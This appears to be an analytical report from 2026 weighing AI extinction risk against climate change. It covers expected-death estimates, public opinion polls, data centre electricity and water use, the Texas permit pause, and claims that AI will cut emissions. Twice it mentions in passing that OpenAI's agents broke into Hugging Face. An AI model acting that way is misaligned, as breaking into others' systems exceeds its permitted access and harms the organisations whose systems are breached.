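Suppose, for the sake of the example, that the AI figure means a 5 per cent chance that all 8 billion people die by 2050. The expected number of deaths is the probability multiplied by the number who would die:

0.05 × 8 billion = 400 million deaths

| Measure | Climate change | AI catastrophe | Greater threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the most likely outcome | 5 million | 0 | Climate change |
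| Expected deaths | 5 million | 400 million | AI |

On these figures, there is a 95 per cent chance that climate change kills more people than an AI catastrophe does. AI's expected death toll is still 80 times higher, because the other 5 per cent is the chance that it kills everyone. Someone who cares about expected deaths would rank climate change higher only if they thought the chance of human extinction from AI was below 1 in 1,600 (5 million divided by 8 billion), as Hattiangadi and colleagues presumably do.

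Both inputs are weak. The WHO counted only a few causes of death, such as heat, malaria and malnutrition, and left out wars and a collapse of farming. The survey question had no deadline and covered more than deaths. Using the median of 10 per cent from a year later would double the expected deaths to 800 million.

A better comparison would be between the extreme outcomes of AI and climate change. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 10 for AI and 1 in 1,000 for climate change. These are his personal estimates, but AI would still be the greater risk even if he had overstated the ratio between them by a factor of 50.

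### Does one worry crowd out another?

A ranking can do harm even if it is correct, because people may care less about whatever comes second. In *THE CATASTROPHE WE PREFER TO IMAGINE*, Prideaux (2026) describes an evening shortly after the Nepal floods when neighbours gathered round a phone to discuss a 10 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity. She suspects some of them hadn't heard about the floods. A writer in The Spectator Australia made the opposite complaint a few weeks earlier. In what he admits was an unscientific count, he found 156 articles on hosepipe bans in one weekend and almost nothing on the drone.

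Psychologists use the term "finite pool of worry" for the idea that people have a limited capacity for worry, so their concern about one danger should fall as their concern about another rises. Elke Weber drew on it in 2006 to help explain why global warming didn't frighten people more. She cited a study of Argentine farmers whose worries about the weather and about politics seemed to trade off in this way.

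Covid was a much harsher test. Evensen and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after the pandemic had killed tens of thousands of people in the country. They found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen, and respondents rated it a bigger threat than Covid. Concern might have dipped in March and recovered by June, and the study can't show how it would have changed without the pandemic. But if a pandemic at its height didn't reduce concern about climate change for long, a frightening article about AI probably won't either.

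Smirnov and Hsieh (2022) studied Twitter from 2019 to 2021 and found fewer posts about climate change on days with more Covid cases and deaths. This shows a drop in attention, not necessarily in worry, since people can stop posting about the climate and stay just as worried about it. News programmes and parliaments do have to choose between subjects, because their time is fixed.

American news coverage fits this distinction fairly well. *The most important thing we're not talking about* (Kamenetz) reports that total climate coverage has fallen by roughly half since 2023, and that ABC, CBS and NBC together gave it 8 hours and 25 minutes in all of 2025. Yet *The Wrong Apocalypse* (Cymposium, 2026) cites a March 2026 Gallup poll in which 44 per cent of Americans said they worried "a great deal" about climate change, close to the record. The Nation's *We Can't Surrender to Climate Destruction*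 also finds that coverage is collapsing while the public remains concerned. Most of the fall came before the AI alarm of autumn 2026, so talk of extinction can't have caused it. AI news in general may have displaced some climate coverage, along with wars, the economy and Donald Trump.

How much the two causes compete also depends on whether they draw on the same people. In *Existential Risks in an Age of Science*, Schliesser (2026) thinks that fears of climate and AI apocalypse have captured two almost separate groups, one coded as centre-left and the other as libertarian right. If he is right, few supporters have to choose between them. Where the groups overlap, one concern can add to the other. In *A human environmentalism*, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben calls the greenhouse effect "by far the biggest threat" but also argues for pulling the plug on AI, partly because serious people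 think it could kill billions.

### Extinction stories and AI's present harms

Critics make a similar charge within the AI debate. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that talk of apocalypse or redemption distracts people from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of AI catastrophe distracts the public from AI's immediate harms. In three online experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms, or emphasized its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias. Whichever headlines they read, people were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

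This is good evidence against the idea that extinction stories use up the public's concern. It doesn't fully answer Lennard, because a few headlines in a survey are different from months of coverage, and she is partly complaining about what journalists and executives choose to discuss. A legislator who spends a year on superintelligence has less time for data centres, however worried voters remain. Hoes and Gilardi also didn't ask about the climate. They could repeat the experiment with the claim that AI is a greater threat than climate change and measure concern about warming afterwards. That claim might reduce concern more than an ordinary AI warning would, because it explicitly tells people that climate change is less important.

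### Polls that rank the threats

In polls that list both dangers, climate change has usually ranked higher than AI. In April 2023, YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were that each of several threats would end the human race. Forty-six per cent were very or somewhat concerned about AI, slightly fewer than about climate change and far fewer than about nuclear weapons. Respondents could give several threats the same rating. Later that spring, the research organization Rethink Priorities instead asked Americans to choose the single most likely cause of human extinction. Nuclear war came first, and only about 4 per cent chose AI, far fewer than chose climate change.

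These two results are compatible. Nearly half the public could imagine AI ending humanity, but hardly anyone thought it was the most likely cause of humanity's end. Both polls predate the events of 2026, so the results might be different now.

For its *Global Risks Report 2026*, published that January, the World Economic Forum asked a more select group of over 1,300 experts and leaders to rate how severe each of 33 risks would be over the next two and ten years. Over ten years, extreme weather ranked first and "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" fifth. Over two years, extreme weather ranked fourth and AI thirtieth. Unlike Hinton, these respondents expected severe harm from the weather soon and from AI only later. They answered in 2025, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

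## Data centres as the public link between AI and climate

Many people connect AI with climate change through data centres rather than by comparing the two dangers. They have heard that these buildings, which house the computers that run AI, use a great deal of electricity and water, or that a company wants to build one near their home. In AP-NORC's *Public attitudes toward climate policy, technology, and the environment* (2025), 41 per cent of Americans said they were very or extremely concerned about AI's effect on the environment, a larger share than for meat production or air travel. Livestock causes more than a tenth of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, far more than data centres do, so the size of each industry's emissions cannot explain the ranking.

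### Electricity, carbon and water

The usual figures for data centres' electricity use come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver* reports the IEA's estimate that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, the unit on household bills. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that data centres' use grew by 17 per cent that year, while world electricity demand grew by 3 per cent.

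That brought the total to 485 TWh. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects 950 TWh for 2030, around 3 per cent of world electricity demand. The forecast has barely changed since 2025, when the IEA expected 945 TWh, slightly more than Japan uses.

Much of this electricity is not used for AI, because data centres also run email, video and banking. The IEA expects electricity use by AI-focused data centres to triple between 2025 and 2030, while the total roughly doubles, from 485 to 950 TWh. Tripling means growing by twice the 2025 level, and the total grows by only 465 TWh. Unless other data centres' use shrinks, AI-focused centres therefore used at most about 232 TWh in 2025, or 48 per cent of the total. The real share is probably lower, since other computing is growing too. The distinction between the two kinds of centre is also imprecise, because some AI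 runs in ordinary ones.

Carbon estimates depend on how many servers companies install and which power plants supply them. Fortune (2026) cites a Cornell study projecting that AI's growth would add 24 to 44 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2030, equivalent to putting 5 to 10 million more cars on American roads. Even the top of that range is less than 1 per cent of current US emissions, but it would still be a large addition when emissions are supposed to fall.

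Water use is harder to count. Fortune reports that American data centres used 17 billion gallons in 2023, three times the 2014 figure. The average American uses roughly 30,000 gallons a year at home, so this equals the household use of about 570,000 people. The forecast for AI in 2030 equals the household use of 6 to 10 million people. The two figures are not directly comparable. The forecast is so much higher partly because it includes water used by the power plants that supply the data centres, while the 2023 figure covers only water used at the data centres themselves.

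### A year of questions and one campus

AI companies publish little about the energy their products use. In June 2025 Sam Altman wrote that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours. Two months later Google put the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant at 0.24 watt-hours. Altman did not explain how OpenAI reached its figure or what it counted as an average query. Google described its method, but its figure excludes images, video and the energy used to train the model. Both figures are more than a year old, and they are a poor guide to the energy used by agents, which may call a model hundreds of times to finish one task.

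Someone who asks 20 questions a day for a year would use, by Altman's figure:

0.34 × 20 × 365 = 2,482 watt-hours, or about 2.5 kilowatt-hours

By Google's figure, a year of questions would use about 1.8 kilowatt-hours. An average American home uses around 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year, so the questions add about as much as the home uses in two hours. They emit roughly a kilogram of carbon dioxide, as much as a petrol car emits in about four kilometres. If each question became an agent's task needing 100 times the energy, a hypothetical multiple, the total would be about 250 kilowatt-hours, or 2.4 per cent of the home's electricity.

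A single site can be enormous by comparison. In September 2026 the software company Oracle told investors that six of the eight buildings on a campus in Abilene, Texas, were complete. Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*, gives Epoch AI's estimate that these six amount to 618 megawatts. At full power all year, they would use:

618 megawatts × 8,760 hours ≈ 5.4 million megawatt-hours, or 5.4 TWh

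The campus is in a city of roughly 130,000 people, but its 618 megawatts would power about 515,000 American homes. That would also be enough to answer 20 short questions a day for more than two billion people. The campus will not always run at full power, and it does much heavier work than answering short questions. But 618 megawatts is already about 0.7 per cent of the highest demand the Texas grid has ever met.

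Even if a single chatbot question hardly matters, people have good reason to ask what a data centre campus will do to the local grid. Kern thinks the projects that get built tend to bring their own power supply, which eases the strain on the grid but often means new gas plants nearby. The benefits are also disputed. Oracle has said the Abilene project will provide 1,000 long-term jobs, while the Texas Tribune put the number needed to run it at about 100. Abilene's sales tax revenue was running 34 per cent above the previous year's, and its rents have risen by nearly half.

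### The Texas pause

Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had courted data centres for years. In 2015 he signed a law that exempted large ones from sales tax for 20 years, and in November 2025 he called the state the "epicenter of AI development" (Mesa, 2026, *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*). Then rural communities began to fight projects they feared would strain the grid and drain local water. On 30 June 2026 Abbott, who was running for re-election, said Texas had to eliminate the tax break.

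On 3 August, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered the state's electricity regulator and its grid operator, ERCOT, to audit every data centre seeking a grid connection. No project could move forward until they had finished, according to *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that developers had asked to connect 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record demand, and that data centres accounted for about 90 per cent of the requested capacity. Few people expect most of that capacity to be connected. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the regulator, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here".

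Auditors wanted to know each project's water use, tax breaks, cooling technology and owners, according to E&E News' *Texas governor puts data center grid approvals on hold*. *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals* (Cobler, 2026) reported in mid-August that the audit might cover 300 projects, but by November there were 465. Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting* (2026) describes two further orders in September, one requiring a separate audit of water use and the other telling the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres.

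The halt was incomplete at first. Kern cites a report by the campaign groups FracTracker and Public Citizen that within days the agency had mailed preliminary approvals for three gas-fired power projects to supply data centres. Abbott's press secretary replied that the agency had approved no permits. The groups also noticed that some construction permits were still going through. The agency suspended them, shut down its automated filing system and made developers apply on paper, according to *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, a Texas Tribune article reprinted in La Nación.

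Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called the pause a "scam" and predicted that he would lift it on 4 November, the day after the election. She beat him on 3 November. On 13 November his office told the environmental agency that ERCOT had finished gathering information on community impacts, and by 16 November the agency was reviewing permits again. ERCOT did not plan to present its findings until 10 December. The first permit after the pause seems to have gone to SpaceX, for a $24 billion project at its Texas base. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* says Hinojosa has promised a moratorium until lawmakers pass stricter rules. She takes office on 19 January.

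The audit began three weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but its reported questions were about cooling equipment and tax breaks. None were about what the models in the data centres could do, which a grid operator has no reason to ask. Still, a Republican governor, his Democratic challenger and communities across the state argued about data centres for months and said very little about AI itself.

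### A year of polls

American opinion turned against data centres quickly. In December 2025, *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) found voters evenly divided over having one in their community. In April 2026, *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (Global Strategy Group, 2026) found opponents nine points ahead. Global Strategy Group worked on both polls, the first for Navigator, a polling project whose advisers come mostly from progressive groups, and the second for Climate Power, which campaigns for clean energy.

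Heatmap, a climate and energy news outlet, commissioned a poll of 4,118 voters in late May. More than 7 in 10 opposed a data centre near where they live, up from just over 4 in 10 the previous autumn. Majorities of Democrats (66 per cent) and Republicans (55 per cent) also backed a national halt to construction. *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (NationofChange, 2026) reports that opposition reached three-quarters in August and that more than 530 counties and towns had restricted or banned data centres.

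Another poll that May found half as much opposition, with 34 per cent of 6,872 voters opposing a local data centre (Axios, *Data centers become the face of AI backlash*, 2026). The consultancy Milltown Partners, which advises leading AI companies, ran the poll. Its clients would prefer the lower figure, but so many pollsters have asked the question that this is unlikely to fully explain the difference.

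| Interviews or report | Source | Support (%) | Oppose (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Russell and colleagues | 36 | 32 |
| February–March 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 21 | 49 |
| April 2026 | Global Strategy Group | 35 | 44 |
| May 2026 | The Washington Times, reporting a Gallup poll | 27 | about 70 |
| May 2026 | Axios, reporting Milltown Partners | 38 | 34 |
| May 2026 | Heatmap | not given | over 70 |
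| June–July 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 14 | 61 |

The three polls with the least opposition all recruited people from online survey panels, whose members may be more comfortable with technology than other people. The answer options also affect the results. Almost nobody was undecided on Gallup's question, while a quarter of Annenberg's summer respondents neither supported nor opposed a data centre. The safest conclusion is that opposition has grown, because it rose in surveys that repeated a question. It rose 12 points in about four months in Annenberg's polls, and by more over a longer period in Heatmap's.

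The gap between the parties is also widening. The Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* (2026) reports that between January and July, opposition to a data centre within three miles of home rose from 33 to 53 per cent among Harris voters, but only from 26 to 33 per cent among Trump voters. Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026), produced for a pro-technology think tank, calls the strength of feeling "uniquely American" for now.

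A Politico poll asked people which concern about AI mattered most to them. Higher electricity costs came first at 29 per cent, followed by blackouts at 24 and job losses at 21, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*. Such rankings depend on the concerns listed. For *What concerns people about AI?*, Travis M. had 403 Americans rate 16 concerns in October 2025, and misinformation came top. The list included superintelligence and the suffering of AI systems but not data centres, which became a prominent worry during the study.

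### Do opponents object to the building or to AI?

If protesters oppose data centres because they fear AI, they are a large and ready audience for warnings about catastrophe, but if they only want lower bills, they may not be interested.

Andy Masley, a blogger who worries about advanced AI but spends much of his time correcting claims about its footprint, thinks the backlash against data centres is mostly about the buildings themselves. He calculates that between 14 and 27 per cent of opponents mentioned AI when Gallup asked them for their reasons in their own words. He also points out that Amazon's warehouses are popular, which they probably wouldn't be if people wanted to punish technology companies. He admits that this conclusion is convenient for him.

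Researchers at the University of Virginia reached a different conclusion after running a randomized experiment that compared data centres with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) says people weigh the pros and cons of the other facilities, but that with data centres "they are passing judgment on the AI industry at large". An experiment like this can detect influences that people don't mention, or don't notice, when asked for their reasons.

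Separating the level of opposition from its growth makes the two findings easier to reconcile. Dislike of the AI industry may well make a data centre less welcome than a warehouse, but it is a poor explanation for the rise in opposition in 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that opposition to data centres jumped while expectations of AI's effect on the country did not change. Heavy users of AI were more hopeful about it, but 60 per cent of them opposed a local data centre, nearly as many as the 64 per cent of people who never used it.

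In the Milltown poll, only 8 per cent of opponents knew of a data centre near their home, so few can be reacting to one they have seen. They are probably reacting to news about bills and water, as Masley suggests.

### Allies with an address

A warning about losing control of AI gives most listeners nothing to do, whereas a planned data centre has a known site and a scheduled permit hearing where residents can object. Some organizers want to use the permit process as leverage, because a company that needs a town's permission to build has to listen to the town. Brookings cites a count of 75 projects, worth $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026.

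The protests also bring together people who are usually divided over climate politics. Spotlight PA (2026) describes residents who turn up because of light pollution, greenhouse gases or existential fears about AI, and quotes a finding that Republican officials talk more about tax breaks and the grid while Democrats stress the environment. Heatmap's reporter spoke to an organizer in a deeply conservative Missouri county where people were fighting an Amazon data centre despite the White House's support for such projects. An advocate who compared AI to global warming at a meeting there might alienate half the audience, but could talk about electricity bills without difficulty.

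Axios' *Data center backlash echoes fossil fuel politics* (2026) compares opposition to data centres with the campaign against the Keystone XL oil pipeline, in which protesters opposed one piece of infrastructure as a way to fight a much larger danger. Jane Kleeb, who helped lead that campaign in Nebraska, now works against data centres and says opposition to them has grown far faster. Campaigners stopped Keystone XL, but most fossil-fuel development continued, and states generally tightened their rules instead of shutting the industry down.

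Environmental groups disagree about how far to go in restricting data centres. TRANSCEND's *Climate Activists Take on a New Foe* reports that Greenpeace USA and Food & Water Watch were among the groups backing a moratorium, while the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council were not. The Sierra Club wants companies to run their data centres on clean energy.

### When the complaint has its own remedy

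Clean energy would satisfy many other opponents too. Voters in the Climate Power poll opposed a local data centre by 9 points but supported one by 31 points if it ran on clean energy instead of fossil fuels. The real swing is probably smaller, because the poll's sponsor would have welcomed that result and a real solar farm could draw local opposition of its own. But the result points to a serious problem for people worried about catastrophe, because a data centre that runs on solar power, recycles its water and pays for its own power lines can train the same model as one that runs on fossil fuels.

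Masley doubts that local victories against data centres slow AI much. He cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in a single state would delay progress by 5 to 10 hours, even if nobody built the blocked projects elsewhere. Companies train their most advanced models at perhaps a dozen campuses, and as far as Masley knows, no protest has stopped any of them. Most other data centres run finished models for customers. Blocking those makes AI slower and more expensive for the public while the training that worries him continues.

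He is also concerned that a moratorium lets politicians look tough on AI without regulating it. Once a governor has paused construction, a bill that requires safety tests may look like more of the same. This is plausible, but voters have shown little sign of it so far. In Annenberg's surveys, 68 per cent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, the same as before opposition to data centres jumped. The backlash apparently neither reduced nor increased demand for regulation. Legislators have limited time, though, and Abbott's list of possible new laws covered cooling, noise and tax breaks.

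Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, make a similar complaint for different reasons. They think data centres distract people from the wealth and political influence of AI companies, and that the companies may prefer this because they can lose some sites without much harm. In Saline Township, Michigan, local officials voted against a data centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued the town of 3,000 people, which settled, and construction went ahead. Protesters do better against projects that might never have been built anyway, so the $130 billion total probably overstates their effect.

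Schneier and Sanders also dismiss talk of superintelligence as a distraction that profits AI companies. An advocate who looks for allies at a data centre protest will therefore meet people with their own idea of what the protest is about.

The amount AI companies spend trying to win the fight over data centres, however, suggests that they do not welcome it. Heatmap traced advertising campaigns in at least eight states to a nonprofit created by the industry's main trade group. One video aimed at Texans had more than 12 million views. The group would not disclose its budget, so outsiders cannot use its spending to judge how worried its members are.

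Masley makes one large exception to his doubts, for a national moratorium combined with strict controls on chip exports. This could slow the training of frontier models, and he thinks it might be good policy. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed the moratorium. Scattered local bans could instead reduce safety if they push companies abroad or into smaller buildings, which inspectors would find harder to spot than a few huge campuses.

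### Exaggerated claims about water

Some of the most popular arguments against data centres are wrong. Masley objects to a New York Times headline about taps running dry after Meta built a data centre next door, because the story was about the centre's construction, not the water it used once it was running. Politicians have repeated that data centres raised household electricity bills by 267 per cent, but that figure was for wholesale prices at one point on the grid, near a nuclear plant in New York that had recently closed.

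Estimates of the water used to produce a single chatbot answer differ by a factor of more than a thousand. In 2024 the Washington Post estimated that a 100-word email written by AI used about half a litre, and Altman later said an average query used about a third of a millilitre. For someone who asks 20 questions a day, these estimates come to about 3,800 litres and 2.3 litres a year. The Post's figure included water used by power plants and was for an older model, while Altman did not say what he had counted. Even 3,800 litres is about 3 per cent of what an average American uses at home in a year.

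Water use can be a real local problem, since one large user may matter a good deal in a dry county, whatever the national average. *Expect the Data Center Backlash To Get Worse* (2026), in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, argues that the Stratos project in Utah would not increase overall water consumption, but so many angry residents came to the county's hearing that officials had to move it to the fairgrounds. Companies have helped create this distrust. One of Abbott's reasons for the Texas audit was that some data centres had not answered a state survey about their power and water use.

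People who correct exaggerations can also make mistakes. Masley once cited a survey as evidence that support for a data centre rose by 31 points when voters learned that it would recycle its water. A reader pointed out that 31 per cent of voters had become more supportive, which doesn't show how much overall support changed, and Masley withdrew the claim.

Advocates who want AI slowed down for any reason may be tempted not to correct false figures for data centres' water use that help their cause. Masley argues that this would most damage the credibility of people who warn about extinction, because they are already asking the public to believe something extraordinary. He says he knows of no AI safety group that spreads the false figures. If a campaigner knowingly exaggerated a local data centre's water use, which anyone can check against a meter, residents who found out would have little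 reason to trust that campaigner about superintelligence.

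## The claim that AI will solve climate change

People who object to data centres' emissions often hear that AI will eventually cut far more emissions than it causes. If so, slowing AI development could harm the climate, and environmentalists should want companies to develop it faster.

### What the developers promised

Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who co-wrote the 2023 call for an IPCC for AI, made the best-known version of this claim in October 2024. When an interviewer asked whether the world could meet AI's energy needs and still keep to its climate goals, Schmidt replied that it would miss the goals regardless, "because we're not organized to do it", according to ITPro's *We're not going to hit the climate goals anyway*. He admitted that AI's energy needs would be a problem, but said he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it". Computing's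 *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt urges AI acceleration, dismisses climate goals* also quotes him as saying "we're not going to get there through conservation".

Marcus, in *Eric Schmidt's Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, points out that Schmidt has a large stake in companies that build AI. This is a reason to check the claim carefully, though it doesn't make it false. A bigger weakness is the step from missing the climate goals to betting on AI. The energy analyst Ketan Joshi (2026), in *The AI Climate Hoax*, calls such statements "tactical fatalism". Each extra tonne of emissions adds to the warming even after a target is missed.

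Sam Altman had been even more hopeful a few weeks earlier. In an essay reported in PC Gamer's *OpenAI's CEO vision of humanity's AI-powered glorious future*, he listed "fixing the climate" among AI's coming triumphs, along with establishing a space colony and discovering all of physics. The technology writer M. G. Siegler says the vague timelines reduce the risk of under-delivering. Dario Amodei promised less about the climate that autumn. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) suggested that AI could compress a century of progress into five to ten years, but climate was not among the five areas he focused on.

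By 2026 Altman was defending AI's energy use differently. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage*, reports that he told an audience in India, "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human." He was excusing the electricity use and made no promise about the climate. Amodei came closer to making one in his September essay, at least as his critics Hattiangadi and colleagues describe it. They say he wants companies to avoid catastrophe so that they can build beneficial AGI, which would end disease and solve the climate crisis. But Amodei was calling for a slower pace, so someone can believe in the climate benefits without wanting AI companies to speed up.

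### Four premises

Schmidt was answering a question and did not set out a full argument. A case against slowing AI would need something like these premises:

1. AI will cut emissions by more than it adds.
2. The cuts need frontier models.
3. Slowing work on those models would delay the cuts.
4. The delay would do more harm than the slowdown would prevent.

The claim that AI will solve climate change is a clever answer to people who want AI slowed, because many of their likely allies are environmentalists. A campaigner who joined a data centre protest out of concern about warming now hears that the protest will make warming worse. However, the argument fails if any of its premises is false, and nearly all published estimates address only whether AI will prevent more emissions than it causes.

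### How much AI might save

In *Green and intelligent*, Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025) made one of the largest academic estimates of how much AI could cut emissions. They studied power, meat and dairy, and light road vehicles, which together cause nearly half of global emissions. For each low-carbon product, such as electric cars, they rated how affordable, attractive and easy to obtain it would be in 2035 with and without AI. They then converted the ratings into market shares, assuming that new products spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, as earlier technologies did. Finally, they added efficiency gains, such as better forecasts that let a grid use more of its wind and solar power.

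| Sector | How AI would help | Saving in 2035 (billion tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Better use of wind and solar | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | Tastier and cheaper substitutes | 0.9–3.0 |
| Light road vehicles | More shared journeys and cheaper electric cars | 0.5–0.6 |
| Total | | 3.2–5.4 |

Stern and colleagues put emissions from data centres at 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes in the same year, so even their lowest estimate of the savings is twice their highest estimate of these emissions. But more than half of the 5.4 billion tonnes at the top of the savings range comes from meat and dairy. That saving would require substitutes to win between 27 and 50 per cent of the market, compared with 8 to 14 per cent without AI. Software might improve the taste of substitutes, but the saving also depends on people wanting to eat them.

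The researchers also left out rebound effects, which occur when greater efficiency leads people to consume more. They did not count AI that helps polluting industries, such as software that finds oil. But they covered only three sectors, so savings elsewhere could be large.

The IEA reached a smaller figure by considering only applications that already exist. IEA's *AI and climate change* estimates that widespread use of these applications in industry, transport and buildings would save 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035. Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025) puts this at about 5 per cent of energy-related emissions, and the agency called it "far smaller than what is needed to address climate change". In RiEnergia, members of the IEA team conclude that people have exaggerated both the fear that AI will greatly accelerate warming and the hope that it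 will solve the problem by itself.

### Joshi's review of the evidence

AI companies have often quoted larger savings on weaker evidence. For years Google said that AI could reduce global emissions by 5 to 10 per cent by 2030. Joshi traced this figure to a 2021 blog post by the consulting firm BCG, which had extrapolated it from its "experience with clients". Google was still using the figure in April 2025, in policy advice to the European Union.

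For his 2026 review, Joshi collected 154 claims that some use of AI reduces emissions. They came from eight sources, five of them published by Google or Microsoft or written by a Microsoft executive. He recorded what evidence each claim cited:

| Evidence cited | Share of claims (%) |
|---|---|
| Published academic research | 26 |
| Company publications | 29 |
| Media, campaign groups, institutions or unpublished papers | 8 |
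| None | 36 |

Some of the references were very poor. The IEA's report repeated a claim that AI had cut a cruise company's fuel use by 5 per cent, citing a website with no named authors. Google wrote that its tool for mapping sunny roofs would help partners avoid 6 million tonnes of emissions, about 6,000 times the amount emitted by running it. According to a footnote, the 6 million tonnes were the whole benefit of the solar panels, many of which people might have installed anyway.

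Joshi's report also has weaknesses. He counted claims rather than tonnes, so a trivial use of AI counts as much as an important one, and he did not assess the calculations behind the IEA's or Stern's totals. Stern's team claimed that AI would bring the three sectors 36 per cent closer to an ambitious path for cutting emissions, which Joshi misreports as a claim of a 36 per cent reduction in global emissions.

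Environmental groups commissioned the review, and one of them overstated its findings. Stand.earth's *Report exposes Big Tech's AI climate hoax* (2026) says in its headline that 74 per cent of the industry's claims are unproven, but that figure is the share that did not cite a published academic paper. A company can measure a real saving without publishing it in a journal, though outsiders then have little reason to trust the number.

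### Adoption decides the sign

The IEA's figures show how much depends on whether anyone uses these tools. The agency's latest projection for data centres is about 350 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035. Its possible saving is 1,400 million tonnes, so the two cancel out when companies and households achieve this share of it:

350 ÷ 1,400 = 25 per cent

| Share of the possible saving achieved | Saving (million tonnes) | Data-centre emissions (million tonnes) | Net effect (million tonnes) |
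|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,400 | 350 | 1,050 fewer |
| 50% | 700 | 350 | 350 fewer |
| 25% | 350 | 350 | None |
| 10% | 140 | 350 | 210 more |

If data centres grow faster and emit 500 million tonnes, RiEnergia's high figure, the break-even point rises to 36 per cent. If rebound effects also cancel half the savings, it rises to 71 per cent. The comparison overstates AI's emissions a little, because AI accounts for only part of data centres' emissions. Attributing half of the 350 million tonnes to AI would lower the break-even point to 12.5 per cent.

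Even a quarter may be hard to achieve. The IEA warned in 2025 that there was "currently no momentum" to ensure widespread adoption, and that the total effect could be marginal. A year later, energy companies told the IEA that a lack of digital skills was the biggest barrier. They also struggle with fragmented data, and only 10 per cent of the world's electricity use falls under policies that make electricity data open. Eco-Business describes the resulting gap in *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. Schmidt thought the world would miss its climate goals because it was not organized to meet them, but the same lack of organization would keep many AI tools from being used.

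AI could also raise emissions by speeding up economic growth. The IEA estimates that this growth would increase world energy demand by 1 to 4 per cent in 2035. If 1,400 million tonnes is 5 per cent of energy-related emissions, the total is about 28,000 million. Emissions would then go up by 280 to 1,120 million tonnes if they rose in step with energy demand. At the upper end, AI would add slightly more than it saved, even with full adoption. The real increase would probably be smaller, since the IEA expects most of the growth in services and in rich countries. The agency also thinks energy policy and technology will affect demand much more than AI-driven growth.

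AI could therefore reduce emissions overall, and with good policy it probably would. But the result depends on governments and energy companies at least as much as on AI developers. Systemiq, the consultancy that worked on the Stern paper, warned in its press release that commercial incentives for these uses "may be weak" without active public policy.

### Do the savings need frontier models?

Most of the savings in these estimates come from narrow tools, which do one job and don't require general-purpose AI. A grid operator's forecasting model predicts how much power the wind will supply tomorrow, and other software spots methane leaks in satellite images or adjusts a building's heating. The IEA's *AI for energy optimisation and innovation* estimates that AI could free up to 175 gigawatts of extra capacity in existing power lines.

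Of the 154 claims Joshi reviewed, 150 concerned what he calls traditional AI, and only four concerned general chatbots or coding assistants. He defines "traditional" broadly, including text generators with a restricted purpose, such as a chatbot trained only on IPCC reports. He found no case in which a consumer chatbot had produced a substantial, verified reduction in emissions. Joshi cites estimates by the equipment maker Schneider Electric that generative AI will use 6 to 14 times as much energy as traditional AI in 2030.

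David Rolnick, who helped found the field of machine learning for climate, has complained about companies that cite AI that helps the climate as justification for the AI that uses most of the energy. "We can have the former without the latter," he wrote.

Searching for new materials is a harder case. Google DeepMind's GNoME, a specialized model, proposed more than 2 million theoretical crystal structures, some of which might improve batteries or solar panels. But the company also builds frontier systems, and it can pay for such research partly because of them. A general-purpose model might also do more of the work around a discovery, such as reading the literature and planning experiments. Frontier models may therefore have real climate benefits, but the IEA's figure of 1.4 billion tonnes is not evidence for them, because the agency counted only existing applications and no breakthroughs.

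### What a slowdown would cost the climate

The 2026 proposals to slow AI mainly concerned training more capable models. They would not shut down a forecasting tool running on the grid or prevent a utility from hiring people who can use it. Rules that stopped all data centre construction might do more harm. The Jakarta Post notes that technology companies pay for renewable energy projects in the United States while the federal government retreats from climate action, and a sharp fall in AI investment could threaten some of those projects. But it would also reduce the demand leading developers to build new gas plants.

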